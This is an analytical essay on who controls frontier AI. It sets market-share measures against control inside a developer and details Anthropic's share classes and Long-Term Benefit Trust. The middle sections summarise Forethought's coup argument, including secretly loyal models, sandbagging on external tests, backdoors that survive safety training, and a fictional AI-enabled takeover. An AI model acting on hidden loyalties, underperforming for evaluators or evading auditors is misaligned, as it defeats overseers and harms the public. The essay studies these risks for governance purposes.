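# Who Directs Frontier AI: Control Inside a Developer as Distinct from Market Share

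## What market share measures and what it leaves out

A few organisations train the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The best known are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and SpaceX's xAI (Grok). These organisations are the developers, and a frontier system is one at or near the highest capability of its day, whether or not the public can use it. Governments and economists worry that so few organisations control such an important technology, and they usually express this worry in the terms of competition law, such as how many firms there are and how much of the market each one holds. One can also ask how many people inside a developer can decide what its strongest system does, and who could stop them. This section begins with market share because it has the longer history and the better data.

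### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

A firm's market share is its portion of sales or use in a defined market. Competition authorities summarize a whole market in one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares. The index is near zero when a market has many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a firm with 40 per cent of the market adds sixteen times as much to the index as a firm with 10 per cent.

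Suppose three firms divide a market between them, with 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The index is then

40² + 35² + 25² = 1,600 + 1,225 + 625 = 3,450.

Dividing 10,000 by 3,450 gives about 2.9, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. If the two smaller firms merged, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares (2 × 35 × 25 = 1,750), to 5,200. The index would be the same whether one founder ran each firm alone or each firm needed many people to agree before it did anything important.

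*Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023 classifies a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five firms with equal shares give an index of 2,000, and six give 1,667. The agencies presume a merger illegal if it adds more than 100 points to the index and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with a share of over 30 per cent. The companies may rebut the presumption. In a February 2025 memo, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, told staff that the agency would keep using the guidelines until it adopted a revision. The agency has since applied them to AI, and *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports an FTC lawyer's remark that they help in such a volatile field.

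The index for AI depends on what one counts. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, reports in *2026* (2026) that Anthropic took 55 per cent of enterprise spending on direct programming access to models, OpenAI 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent. The squares of those shares sum to 4,067. The firm's shares for the year before (40, 27 and 21 per cent) give 2,770. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an index of only 1,149 from usage on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests on to many companies' models. Counting the frontier models that each developer produced in 2025 gave Akimitsu about 490, and grouping the developers by country gave 5,539 on a partial count for 2026. A weaker estimate in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), based on proxies for sales data, has the index falling from 4,558 in 2023 to 2,086 in 2026, while Menlo's shares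 imply that it rose.

So the same industry can fall well below the 1,800 line or far above it. Part of the gap comes from whether share is measured by spending or by usage. Menlo estimates that open-source models account for 19 per cent of usage but 4 per cent of spending. Both sales and usage figures omit systems that a developer runs only for itself (internal deployment). Such a system has no customers, so its market share is zero however capable it is.

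### What market share is good for

The index is meant to flag risks to prices and quality, and it is useful for that purpose because a firm with few rivals can charge more and try less hard. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, while the number of developers rose from 9 to 47. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight. Firms behave this way when they fear losing customers, and counting the people inside them would not have revealed it. The brief cautions that data on market shares are hard to get, and that a customer's total bill can rise while unit prices fall because AI agents use far more text per task.

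Market share is also a fair first guide to dependence. Many companies build products on a developer's model, and the developer can cut them off. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes how Anthropic withdrew access from Windsurf, a coding start-up, in April 2025 when OpenAI was about to buy it, then from OpenAI itself that August and from xAI in January 2026. The harm from such a decision depends on how many suppliers of similar quality remain. Alternatives still existed when the commentary appeared in March 2026, including cheap open models from China, but the commentary warned that the three leading American firms all had terms of service that let them exclude competitors.

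The OECD brief warns that dominant firms may also use lobbying to shape regulation in their own favour. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who thinks a firm that dominates its market can afford to seek political influence and has good reason to, since that influence can help it stay dominant. This political risk is reason enough for anyone who fears concentrated power over AI to watch the HHI.

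### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Economists and lawyers disagree about whether market shares are bound to concentrate further. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at a lower total cost than two could. Railways are the textbook case, because laying track costs a lot and carrying one more passenger costs very little. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable AI models also tends toward natural monopoly, and the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have made a similar case. Training a frontier model is very expensive, while answering one more question is cheap. Users also generate data that improve the model, and a better model attracts more users, until no competitor can catch the leader.

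In the law review essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute both halves of this. Their main argument is that fast followers can train a model almost as good as the best for a small fraction of the price, because the cost of training a model to a given level halves about every eight months and capability rises only slowly as a developer spends more computing power. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a better one for just over $5 million. Critics reply that the $5 million excludes the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib agree but point out that OpenAI's figure excludes the same kind of cost.

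They add that a fixed cost shuts out rivals only if it is large relative to the revenue it makes possible, and a $1 billion training run is not large for a company that takes in more than $13 billion a year. Developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which depends more on well-made problems than on data from many users. Customers also have different tastes, so several products can coexist. They think some temporary market power may even be desirable, because the prospect of profit encourages innovation.

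The essay is persuasive about prices but less so about the frontier. It estimates that roughly four firms are at the frontier and that the followers are about six months behind. A business that wants a cheap, competent model can easily wait six months. The delay matters more to someone worried about what the owner of the strongest system could do with it before anyone else matches it. The followers have also won little enterprise business. Two developers take 86 per cent of enterprise spending on model access, according to Menlo Ventures.

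Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that their conclusion tells us little about "other kinds of power". They describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only about 1 per cent of it as profit, because they compete so fiercely. None has market power in the economist's sense, yet all are "immensely powerful". Competition in that scenario holds down the price of an answer, but it does not determine who inside each company decides what the systems do.

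### What it means to direct a system

Market concentration can differ greatly from concentration of control, as two imaginary markets show. In the first, five developers have 20 per cent each, and each has a single owner whom nobody can overrule, so five people could each use a frontier system for a private purpose on their own authority. The HHI is 2,000, just above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. In the second, one developer has the entire market, so the HHI is 10,000, five times as high. But nobody there could use a frontier system this way on their own authority, because the company can take no major decision without the consent of its board, a separate safety body and a public regulator, none of which appoints the others.

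The first market offers some protection that the second lacks. If one owner treats a customer badly, the customer can switch to any of the other four. But customers can only leave over something they notice, such as a price rise or a refusal of service, so having five suppliers does little to protect them from an order they never hear about.

To direct a system is to decide what it is trained to do, what it is used for, or whether it runs at all. In practice this comes down to a handful of decisions:

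- which goals the training rewards, and which rules of conduct the model learns (some developers publish the rules in a behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude)
- who may use the system without its safeguards, that is, without the refusals and filters that ordinary users meet
- how much computing power each project gets
- whether to release the system, hold it back or shut it down
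- whom to hire and fire for all of this work

The allocation of computing power gets the least attention, though it can determine what a developer works on. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people, it promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. Fortune (2024) reported, from half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work, that the team received far less, through an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. In March 2025 a new image generator drew more users than OpenAI could serve, and the company moved a large amount of computing power from research to its products. Gizmodo quoted its president, Greg Brockman, as later describing this as "sacrificing the future for the present". Neither decision would have appeared in market statistics, and outsiders know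 of them because people talked about them afterwards.

Hiring and firing belongs on the list because whoever controls it can also control the other items. If a head of training is reluctant to carry out a decision, an executive with this power can appoint someone who is willing, and needs the reluctant person's agreement only until the replacement starts.

### The smallest sufficient group and the check

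The smallest sufficient group is the fewest people whose agreement is enough to make a frontier system carry out a given order. It includes those who must do the work as well as those who give the instruction. For example, a chief executive might want a model to favour one election candidate without telling its users. If a training lead has to alter the data and an engineer has to put the new version into service, and the executive cannot bypass or replace them in time, the group numbers three. If the executive has the access and skill to do it all alone, the group is one. The number also depends on the order. Changing the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation may take one engineer, while retraining it takes a team. A company's owners do not necessarily belong to the group, since shareholders may have no say in what the company does. Economists call this the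 separation of ownership and control.

A check is a person or body outside that group that can both find out about an order and stop or reverse it. An auditor who reads every record but cannot halt anything is not a check, nor is a regulator that can shut a system down but is never told what is going on. A check resembles what political scientists call a veto player, an actor who must agree to any change of policy, except that a check may also step in after the order has gone out.

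The number of people who must agree to a change and the checks on those people can each mislead when considered alone. One developer might let a single executive order any change to the model, but have an independent board that sees every change within a day and can undo it. Another might require six executives to agree, but the six have worked together for years and answer to nobody who can see what they do. The second developer looks six times safer if judged by group size, but it is more dangerous when an abuse suits all six. Group size still matters because a board that can reverse an order within a day cannot stop one that does its damage in an hour. In that case, the only protection left is the number of people who must agree to the order.

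Both are also much harder to observe than market share. Sales appear in accounts and customer surveys, but companies usually don't disclose who can retrain a model or lift its safeguards. Outsiders have to work that out from charters, share registers, court papers and leaks.

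## The argument that a few people inside a developer could hold the power

In April 2025 Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue in detail that people, as well as firms, are a cause for concern. They examine whether a small group, or a single person, could use AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. They think the danger comes mainly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, whether run by companies or by a future government programme.

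Forethought distinguishes concentration between projects, where fewer organisations work at the frontier, from concentration within them. It expects the first partly because training costs keep rising, and it likens frontier AI to a natural monopoly, which Goldstein and Salib dispute. Its other reasons don't depend on that dispute. The first project whose AI can do AI research might pull far ahead of the rest, and a government might merge the projects for security. By 2025, a US congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AI. A project with a long lead could then protect that lead by buying up chips or lobbying for restrictions on its rivals.

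Concentration within a project means fewer people inside it can use its best systems. Forethought considers this the more worrying kind of concentration, and thinks it would be a serious risk even if several companies remained equally advanced.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them may refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell someone about it. A soldier asked to join a coup also has to guess what the other soldiers will do. Forethought thinks mature democracies rarely see coup attempts because soldiers are loyal to their country's institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

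Refusal can matter even when it fails to block an order. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that evening. But the resignations drew national attention to what Nixon had done, and he was out of office within a year. The two men had been unwilling members of the smallest sufficient group described in the previous section, and by leaving it they alerted Congress and the courts.

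An AI workforce trained to obey would remove this obstacle, because the people directing it would not have to win it over or worry that it would resign. Forethought calculates that by 2030 a single project might run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if the software were as efficient as the human brain. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion human workers. Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little against a ruler with such a workforce, and the ruler could even replace the allies who had helped with the coup.

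### How access could shrink to a few people

Many people inside a developer can use its strongest models. Employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which have few safeguards, and the public gets a more restricted version some months later. If an executive used a model for sinister ends, many colleagues would at least know what it could do, and they could use the same model to investigate.

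Access is likely to narrow as models become more dangerous. Giving everyone a system that can design weapons or break into any computer network would be reckless, and Forethought expects developers to keep such abilities from the public for a long time and from many of their own employees. Few people inside the company would object to this precaution. Terrorists and foreign spies are a real threat, and Forethought accepts that the most dangerous abilities should stay out of public hands. But it would share them among several trusted parties, because it thinks the risk of a coup is highest when only one actor has access.

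The restrictions may not apply to the people at the top. A chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of a model, on the grounds that monitoring wastes time or creates legal liability, and a head of state could cite national security. Forethought thinks employees would find it hard to stop either of them. It infers this from the power chief executives generally have over their companies, so the demand is more likely to succeed where nobody can dismiss the executive than where an independent board reads the access logs. Leaders also influence who gets computing power, and a person who can run a million copies of a model has a large advantage over a colleague who can run ten.

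Researchers would normally be the hardest to shut out, because they can't improve a model without using it. Once AI can do the research, the company no longer needs them for it, and perhaps only senior leaders would still have access to the model. In the earlier example of the model that favours one election candidate, AI could do the jobs of both the training lead and the engineer, so the smallest sufficient group would fall from three people to one.

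The leaders could also hide how capable their systems were. When the report came out, nothing required a developer to disclose publicly what its internal models could do. If AI did all the research, no human employee would need to know what the models could do either. A leader might instruct a model to do badly when outsiders tested it, and a regulator that believed the results would have no reason to step in.

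### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three conditions that would make a coup easier. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce openly obeys one person or a small group above everyone else. The second is secret loyalty, where an AI appears to serve the institution or its users but is secretly disposed to serve someone else. The third is exclusive access, where a few people can use a capability that almost nobody else has.

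Singular loyalty could arise from an ordinary argument about productivity. In one of the report's hypothetical scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well, but managers persuade the company that this would slow the work down. The resulting system will help build a secret loyalty into the next model if no law forbids it. In another scenario, an army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority when they conflict. Such questions are hard to settle because leaders have legitimate authority and the law is often unclear, especially in a constitutional crisis.

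Some research suggests that a model can hide a disposition. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Forethought cites, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. But Forethought judged in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. Giving a prominent model a secret loyalty would also have taken so much technical work that somebody would probably have noticed.

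Automation would weaken that protection, since AI systems could do the work with few people watching. The loyalty might also become subtler. Forethought grants that detection methods will improve too, but an auditor could still miss a secret loyalty if the developer had much better AI than the auditor, or withheld the training data and the model's internal workings.

The report uses a fictional project leader, Dr Nathan Reeves, to show how the three conditions could combine. In 2030 the US government merges all frontier development into Project Prometheus and gives Reeves very broad authority over it. When his AI becomes able to improve itself, he gradually replaces the human researchers with systems that answer only to him. He then starts to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making every future system secretly loyal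 to him. His AI workforce does this, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside organisations test the systems and find nothing, because Prometheus is far ahead of anyone who might check its work. The military buys drones, tanks and communication networks that run on the systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

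Each condition helps Reeves bring about the others. Because his workforce is openly loyal to him, he can have a secret loyalty built into an AI system without asking any human engineer to take part. His exclusive access gives him both the adviser that thinks of the plan and the technical advantage that lets him hide it. The secret loyalty could then make his access even more exclusive, because a secretly loyal system can help him fully while performing worse for everyone else or giving his opponents bad advice.

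The researchers are the last people in Reeves's way, and they are gone before he has plotted against anyone. An overseer who waited for signs of a conspiracy would have missed the best moment to step in. The story also depends on a monopoly. If a second project had owned comparable systems, its experts might have found the hidden loyalty, and the military could have used AI from both projects so that each checked the other. Forethought accepts that a single leading project would make a coup significantly more likely. The number of developers therefore matters even when the concern is a few people inside one of them, because a rival developer may be the only outsider skilled enough to catch the abuse.

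### Concentration that nobody plans

A company could lose the same human checks without anyone like Reeves in charge. Skilled researchers are expensive, and AI that can do their work would soon be much cheaper. They might even hold the AI back, as a human partner would now hold back a chess program. A company that kept them on out of loyalty or caution would risk falling behind its competitors, and its shareholders might call that irresponsible. The company could lose these checks without dismissing anybody, because employees who keep their jobs while AI takes over the important work gradually stop knowing what the company is doing.

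Dozens or hundreds of people may see a fair amount of a major model release, and several may look at even a small change. They have friends and former colleagues elsewhere, and one of them might go to a journalist or a regulator if something seemed badly wrong. Boards and investors also rely on what employees tell them, so they too would know less if AI wrote the incident reports and analysed the logs. Colleagues also catch honest mistakes, and a research team is more likely to tell a leader that a plan is foolish than an AI system that flatters its user.

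A company that needs few people is also easier to take over. One executive is far easier to bribe or threaten than a whole team. A government that seized an automated developer might not need engineers to cooperate, as it would at a conventional one. So the executive who gains this control may lose it, and even someone who completely trusts the present leaders has reason to worry.

People inside the industry expect something similar. In *Import AI 443*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) quotes a workshop on automated AI research, which concluded that human oversight would probably decline as AI took on more of the work. Faster progress would also make it harder for anyone, including executives and policymakers, to notice a problem and intervene. Clark describes the two effects as compounding, with less to gain from human involvement as AI contributes more to research.

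Power inside a developer may not become this concentrated. Automation often makes each remaining worker more productive, so a company may hire more people for a time before it needs fewer. This phase would probably be short in AI research, where each extra researcher adds less than the last and AI could fill the new posts. Developers could create a more lasting check by using some of their AI workers for scrutiny, such as auditing code and reporting misconduct. They could also move people from research into oversight, with AI to help them. A leader might also hesitate to take sole control, on moral grounds or because it would make them an obvious target.

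AI auditors would help only if someone other than the executive controlled them, since they would be no check on an executive who could retrain them or switch them off. Someone would also have to decide to pay for this oversight, whereas ordinary cost-cutting would be enough to cause the loss of human researchers.

### What the argument assumes about capability

The full argument requires AI far beyond what existed when Forethought published it. The systems would have to outperform the best human experts, for the same amount of computation, in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They would also have to control robots that could replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought noted wide disagreement about when such AI would arrive, if ever, though many researchers and industry leaders thought five to ten years plausible. It cited a rough estimate that a humanoid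 robot costs $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 an hour after mass production, but acknowledged that robots still needed significant progress to match people at every task.

AI systems with singular or secret loyalties would threaten a state only if governments or armies used them widely. Someone with exclusive access to advanced AI might threaten a state even without such wide use, by secretly designing and building weapons. But this would take factories with almost no human workers and a lead so large that nobody else could respond in time.

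If all these conditions held, part of the conclusion would follow almost by definition. No worker could stop an order by refusing, because obedient AI could do everything the order required. The rest of the argument depends on what is likely. Forethought shows that a leader could have the motive and the opportunity to escape the rules, but not that boards and governments would let the leader do so, or that hiding an AI's loyalty will remain easier than detecting it.

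Several of the steps need much less capable AI than a coup would. A company can restrict a dangerous model, exempt its chief executive and keep quiet about what the model can do using ordinary corporate authority. Replacing the researchers takes AI that can do research, but that AI can be less capable than AI that can defeat an army. So the claim that a few people could direct a frontier system is easier to defend than the claim that they could stage a coup with it. An executive who could secretly slant the advice a model gives to millions of users would have a great deal of political influence without using military force.

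### Companies or people?

Some other warnings about concentrated power over AI leave unclear who would hold it. In June 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argued in the essay *Could a company overpower nations?* that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Developers already need it to find and repair flaws other AI systems could exploit, and armies may eventually need it to defend themselves against other armies' AI. This defense works only while the defenders' systems are roughly as good as the attackers'.

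The leading companies were within a few months of each other when Cotra wrote. But a lead of a few months becomes much more valuable if AI greatly speeds up AI research. If a company is three months ahead and research starts to run ten times as fast, its lead becomes worth 30 months of progress at the old pace. Cotra suggests that the leader's AI might then be the only system good enough to guard against itself. The police and the army would depend on one company, or the company might withhold its best system and use it to develop weapons. Like Forethought's argument, this one depends heavily on how fast progress becomes, as Cotra acknowledges.

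Cotra is mainly concerned with the power a company would hold. She objects to private companies having the power of nation states, and she compares the leading company with its competitors and with the US military. She discusses individuals when she considers whom the AI would obey. She fears that a company might train its AI to be loyal to the company's values or to "the CEO's orders". These are different dangers, because many employees may have a say in a company's values.

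Her two proposals reflect the same division. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally, which would reduce a company's advantage over everyone else. It would do little about a secret loyalty, because customers would be buying the disloyal model. The second concerns people inside the company. It would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them differently. She adds that a third party would have to verify compliance with both. She has also considered keeping several companies level with one another, but thinks a tighter race would leave them less time to make their systems safe.

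It is harder to tell what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has in mind. In September 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he used to worry more about AI concentrating power in a handful of people or companies (The Singju Post, *Transcript OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Interview on Tucker Carlson Show*, 2025). He seems to have become more worried again by August 2026, when he spoke to the podcaster David Senra, but journalists summarized his concern differently. Wheatley's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026) describes a fear of control by a handful of companies or people. A Chinese article based on Business Insider's account, 凤凰网科技's *奥特曼：担心AI落入少数强权之手 有些人过于紧张* (2026), refers to a few companies, models or individuals. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* mentions only powerful companies.

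All three are paraphrases. The journalists' direct quotation, about people deeply controlling the future, concerns the public's influence and does not specify whose power Altman would limit. He was more explicit in an interview with another podcaster, Raj Shamani, which TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reported in November 2026. He said one of the two ways AI could go really wrong is that "one person or company or country gets way too powerful", so he includes individuals but does not single them out.

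In August Altman also suggested that power might concentrate because people who are very frightened of AI escaping human control may feel they have to protect the world, and may give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a reference to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants governments to regulate AI more strictly. Forethought also expects fear of dangerous AI to narrow access to it. But its argument applies to any developer that keeps its strongest models closed, including OpenAI, and to any chief executive who can claim an exemption from the rules, including Altman.

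## Anthropic's share structure: who owns the company and who controls it

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who decide who will be chief executive. On paper, then, the owners of a developer control the person who directs its systems. Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026, is an example of how far the real arrangement can differ.

### Owners, managers and the public

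The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described the usual way control departs from ownership in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They studied the 200 largest American companies outside banking and asked who could actually choose the directors of each. Many had thousands of small shareholders and no large one. The biggest holder of Pennsylvania Railroad stock, for example, owned well under 1 per cent. Most shareholders signed a form that handed their votes to people the managers had picked, so the managers in effect chose their own supervisors. Berle and Means put 44 per cent of the companies in this category. In about a fifth of the 200, a small group kept control through what they called a legal device, such as issuing shares without votes.

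Michael Jensen and William Meckling worked out what separating ownership from control costs in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Suppose a manager who owns an entire company spends $1 million of its money on a jet she doesn't need. She loses the whole $1 million. If she has sold 90 per cent of the shares, she loses only $100,000, so the jet becomes more tempting. Agency costs, as they use the term, are what the owners spend on watching the manager, what she spends on reassuring them, and the loss that remains. They also explain why managers accept supervision. Investors expect some waste and offer less for the shares, so the founder bears the loss when she sells. She can get a better price by agreeing to audits and an independent board.

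This works much less well when the harm falls on the public. Suppose releasing a model early earns a developer $10 billion but does $30 billion of damage to outsiders, and courts make the developer pay for only $2 billion of it. The shareholders gain $8 billion, while everyone together, shareholders included, loses $20 billion. A manager who served the shareholders perfectly would release the model, so giving shareholders more power over the manager would not prevent the damage. The people at risk also can't demand a discount on the shares, because they aren't buying any.

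Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, and in a listed company they must hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Because people harmed by the company can't sue over this balance unless they are shareholders, the public depends heavily on whoever chooses the directors.

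### The five classes of stock

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. The statement describes five classes of common stock, two that carry a claim on the company's profits and three that exist only to allocate votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
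| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to seven co-founders | No | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
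| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic set its listing price at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. When the sale closed on 20 November, the company reported a total of 1.127 billion Class A shares (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus kept the division of votes. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. One of those four seats carries an additional approval requirement.

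The founders' 50.1 per cent gives them control of general shareholder votes, which cover three board seats and most shareholder proposals. The trustees control most of the board. An investor who bought every Class A share on the market would control neither the shareholder votes nor the board.

By Zinner's account, Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 per cent, before a slight dilution from extra shares in the offering. Together they own more than a quarter of the company but have no general votes. The seven founders own less but do have general votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, and that Anthropic placed 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, in a charitable fund. That implies roughly 17 billion shares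 in all, so the founders together own about a tenth of the company.

The founders' financial stake will shrink further, because each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of it. A founder now bears about 1.4 cents of every dollar the company loses. After the gifts, that would fall to about 0.3 cents, but the founders would still hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the gap between power and financial exposure would grow. The pledge also weakens the founders' motive to put profit before safety, which is the conflict that matters more to the public.

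A founder may still vote shares that have been given to charity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities.

### How the founders decide

The seven founders who control the Class F share are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (Anthropic's president and the chair of its board), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, is not among them. Anthropic called him a co-founder when it opened its Singapore office on 14 October, less than two weeks before the filing left him out of the group. The filing determines who has a vote, but a spokesperson maintained that the co-founder title was still fair, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders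 who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the Class F votes, which make up 50.1 per cent of the total, so four founders can decide a general vote even if the other three disagree. If no majority forms, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the ordinary shareholders. For example, if 60 per cent of the Class A votes support a proposal, 60 per cent of the Class F votes do too, and the proposal receives 60 per cent overall.

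That will rarely happen while all seven take part, because seven people voting yes or no cannot tie unless somebody abstains. Anthropic therefore warns investors in the filing that Class A holders generally cannot affect any shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed the trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. It has places for five trustees and had four when the company issued the final prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

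Founders, investors and the public therefore can't vote a trustee out at an annual meeting. But the trustees must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before they appoint a new trustee, and Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors there. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, which makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. The notice requirement gives Amodei, one of the company's two most senior executives, a chance to object before a new trustee takes office, but not a veto.

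The trust also has a secrecy problem. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, complained on 7 October that neither the agreement governing the trust nor a related voting agreement was public. The voting agreement might require the trustees to choose directors in a certain way. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also called the trust opaque and described it as able to stop company decisions.

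*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that the registration statement denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. The charter in force before the listing also entitled them to advance notice of a few major events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If the trust receives such a notice and can get its directors to block the transfer, it is a check as defined earlier. When an order triggers no notice, the trust is a check only if somebody tells the trustees about the order.

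### Replacing the chief executive

Anthropic's shareholders have no vote on whether to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive. In a Delaware company the board normally makes that decision, and four of Anthropic's seven directors are enough when every seat is filled. The four directors whom the trust elects could therefore dismiss him even if all seven founders and every public shareholder objected. The three directors whom the founders elect would need support from at least one of the other four to dismiss him or to block his dismissal.

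If the trust's directors refused to act, the trustees could remove them and elect people who would. If the trustees decide such matters by simple majority, three of the four in office could do this. Replacing an unwilling board majority would then require three trustees and four willing directors.

That describes a full board, which Anthropic has not always had. The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. The board then had three directors elected by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three elected by shareholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). A motion to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive would probably have needed support from Razavi or his sister Daniela.

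The charter at the time also let the chief executive break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. He would clearly have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but if the board had split three to three over delaying a dangerous model, the decision could have fallen to him. So for several months a vacant board seat gave Amodei more power than the trust's formal majority suggested, and the trustees could have ended this by filling the seat.

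Even a board with the votes may find them hard to use. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and that he returned four days later.

### Abolishing the trust's powers

One way to remove the trust itself is to convert its special stock into ordinary shares. Under the charter examined by loops in October, this required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders, so the trustees could block it.

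The other way is to overrule them. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the threshold would rise as the trust gained power. The pre-listing charter contained no such override, so loops presumed that it was in the unpublished trust agreement. The new share classes seem to have changed who takes part in an override. The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees vote on this kind of decision through their Class E shares, which Popular AI describes as carrying a vote on specified protections.

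On that reading, four founders could commit the Class F share but would still need the support of enough employees. Winning that support would be much harder than dismissing a chief executive, since Anthropic has thousands of employees. Employees are also close enough to the work to notice if a safeguard is disappearing. But the founders can influence who gets hired and promoted, and a fight with the trust would probably begin with the founders explaining to their staff why the trustees were wrong. The size of the required majority also matters, because a founder popular with most of the staff could win a simple majority far more easily than three-quarters.

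People who wanted a weaker trust might never need to hold this vote. Even without a change to the charter, the trust would lose much of its influence if the trustees left seats empty, chose directors who always deferred to management, or heard about important decisions too late. If the trust's share passed to somebody who did not care about Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, as Reuters noted. But those provisions call for directors to balance several interests, which leaves a determined board a good deal of freedom.

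### What happens as founders leave

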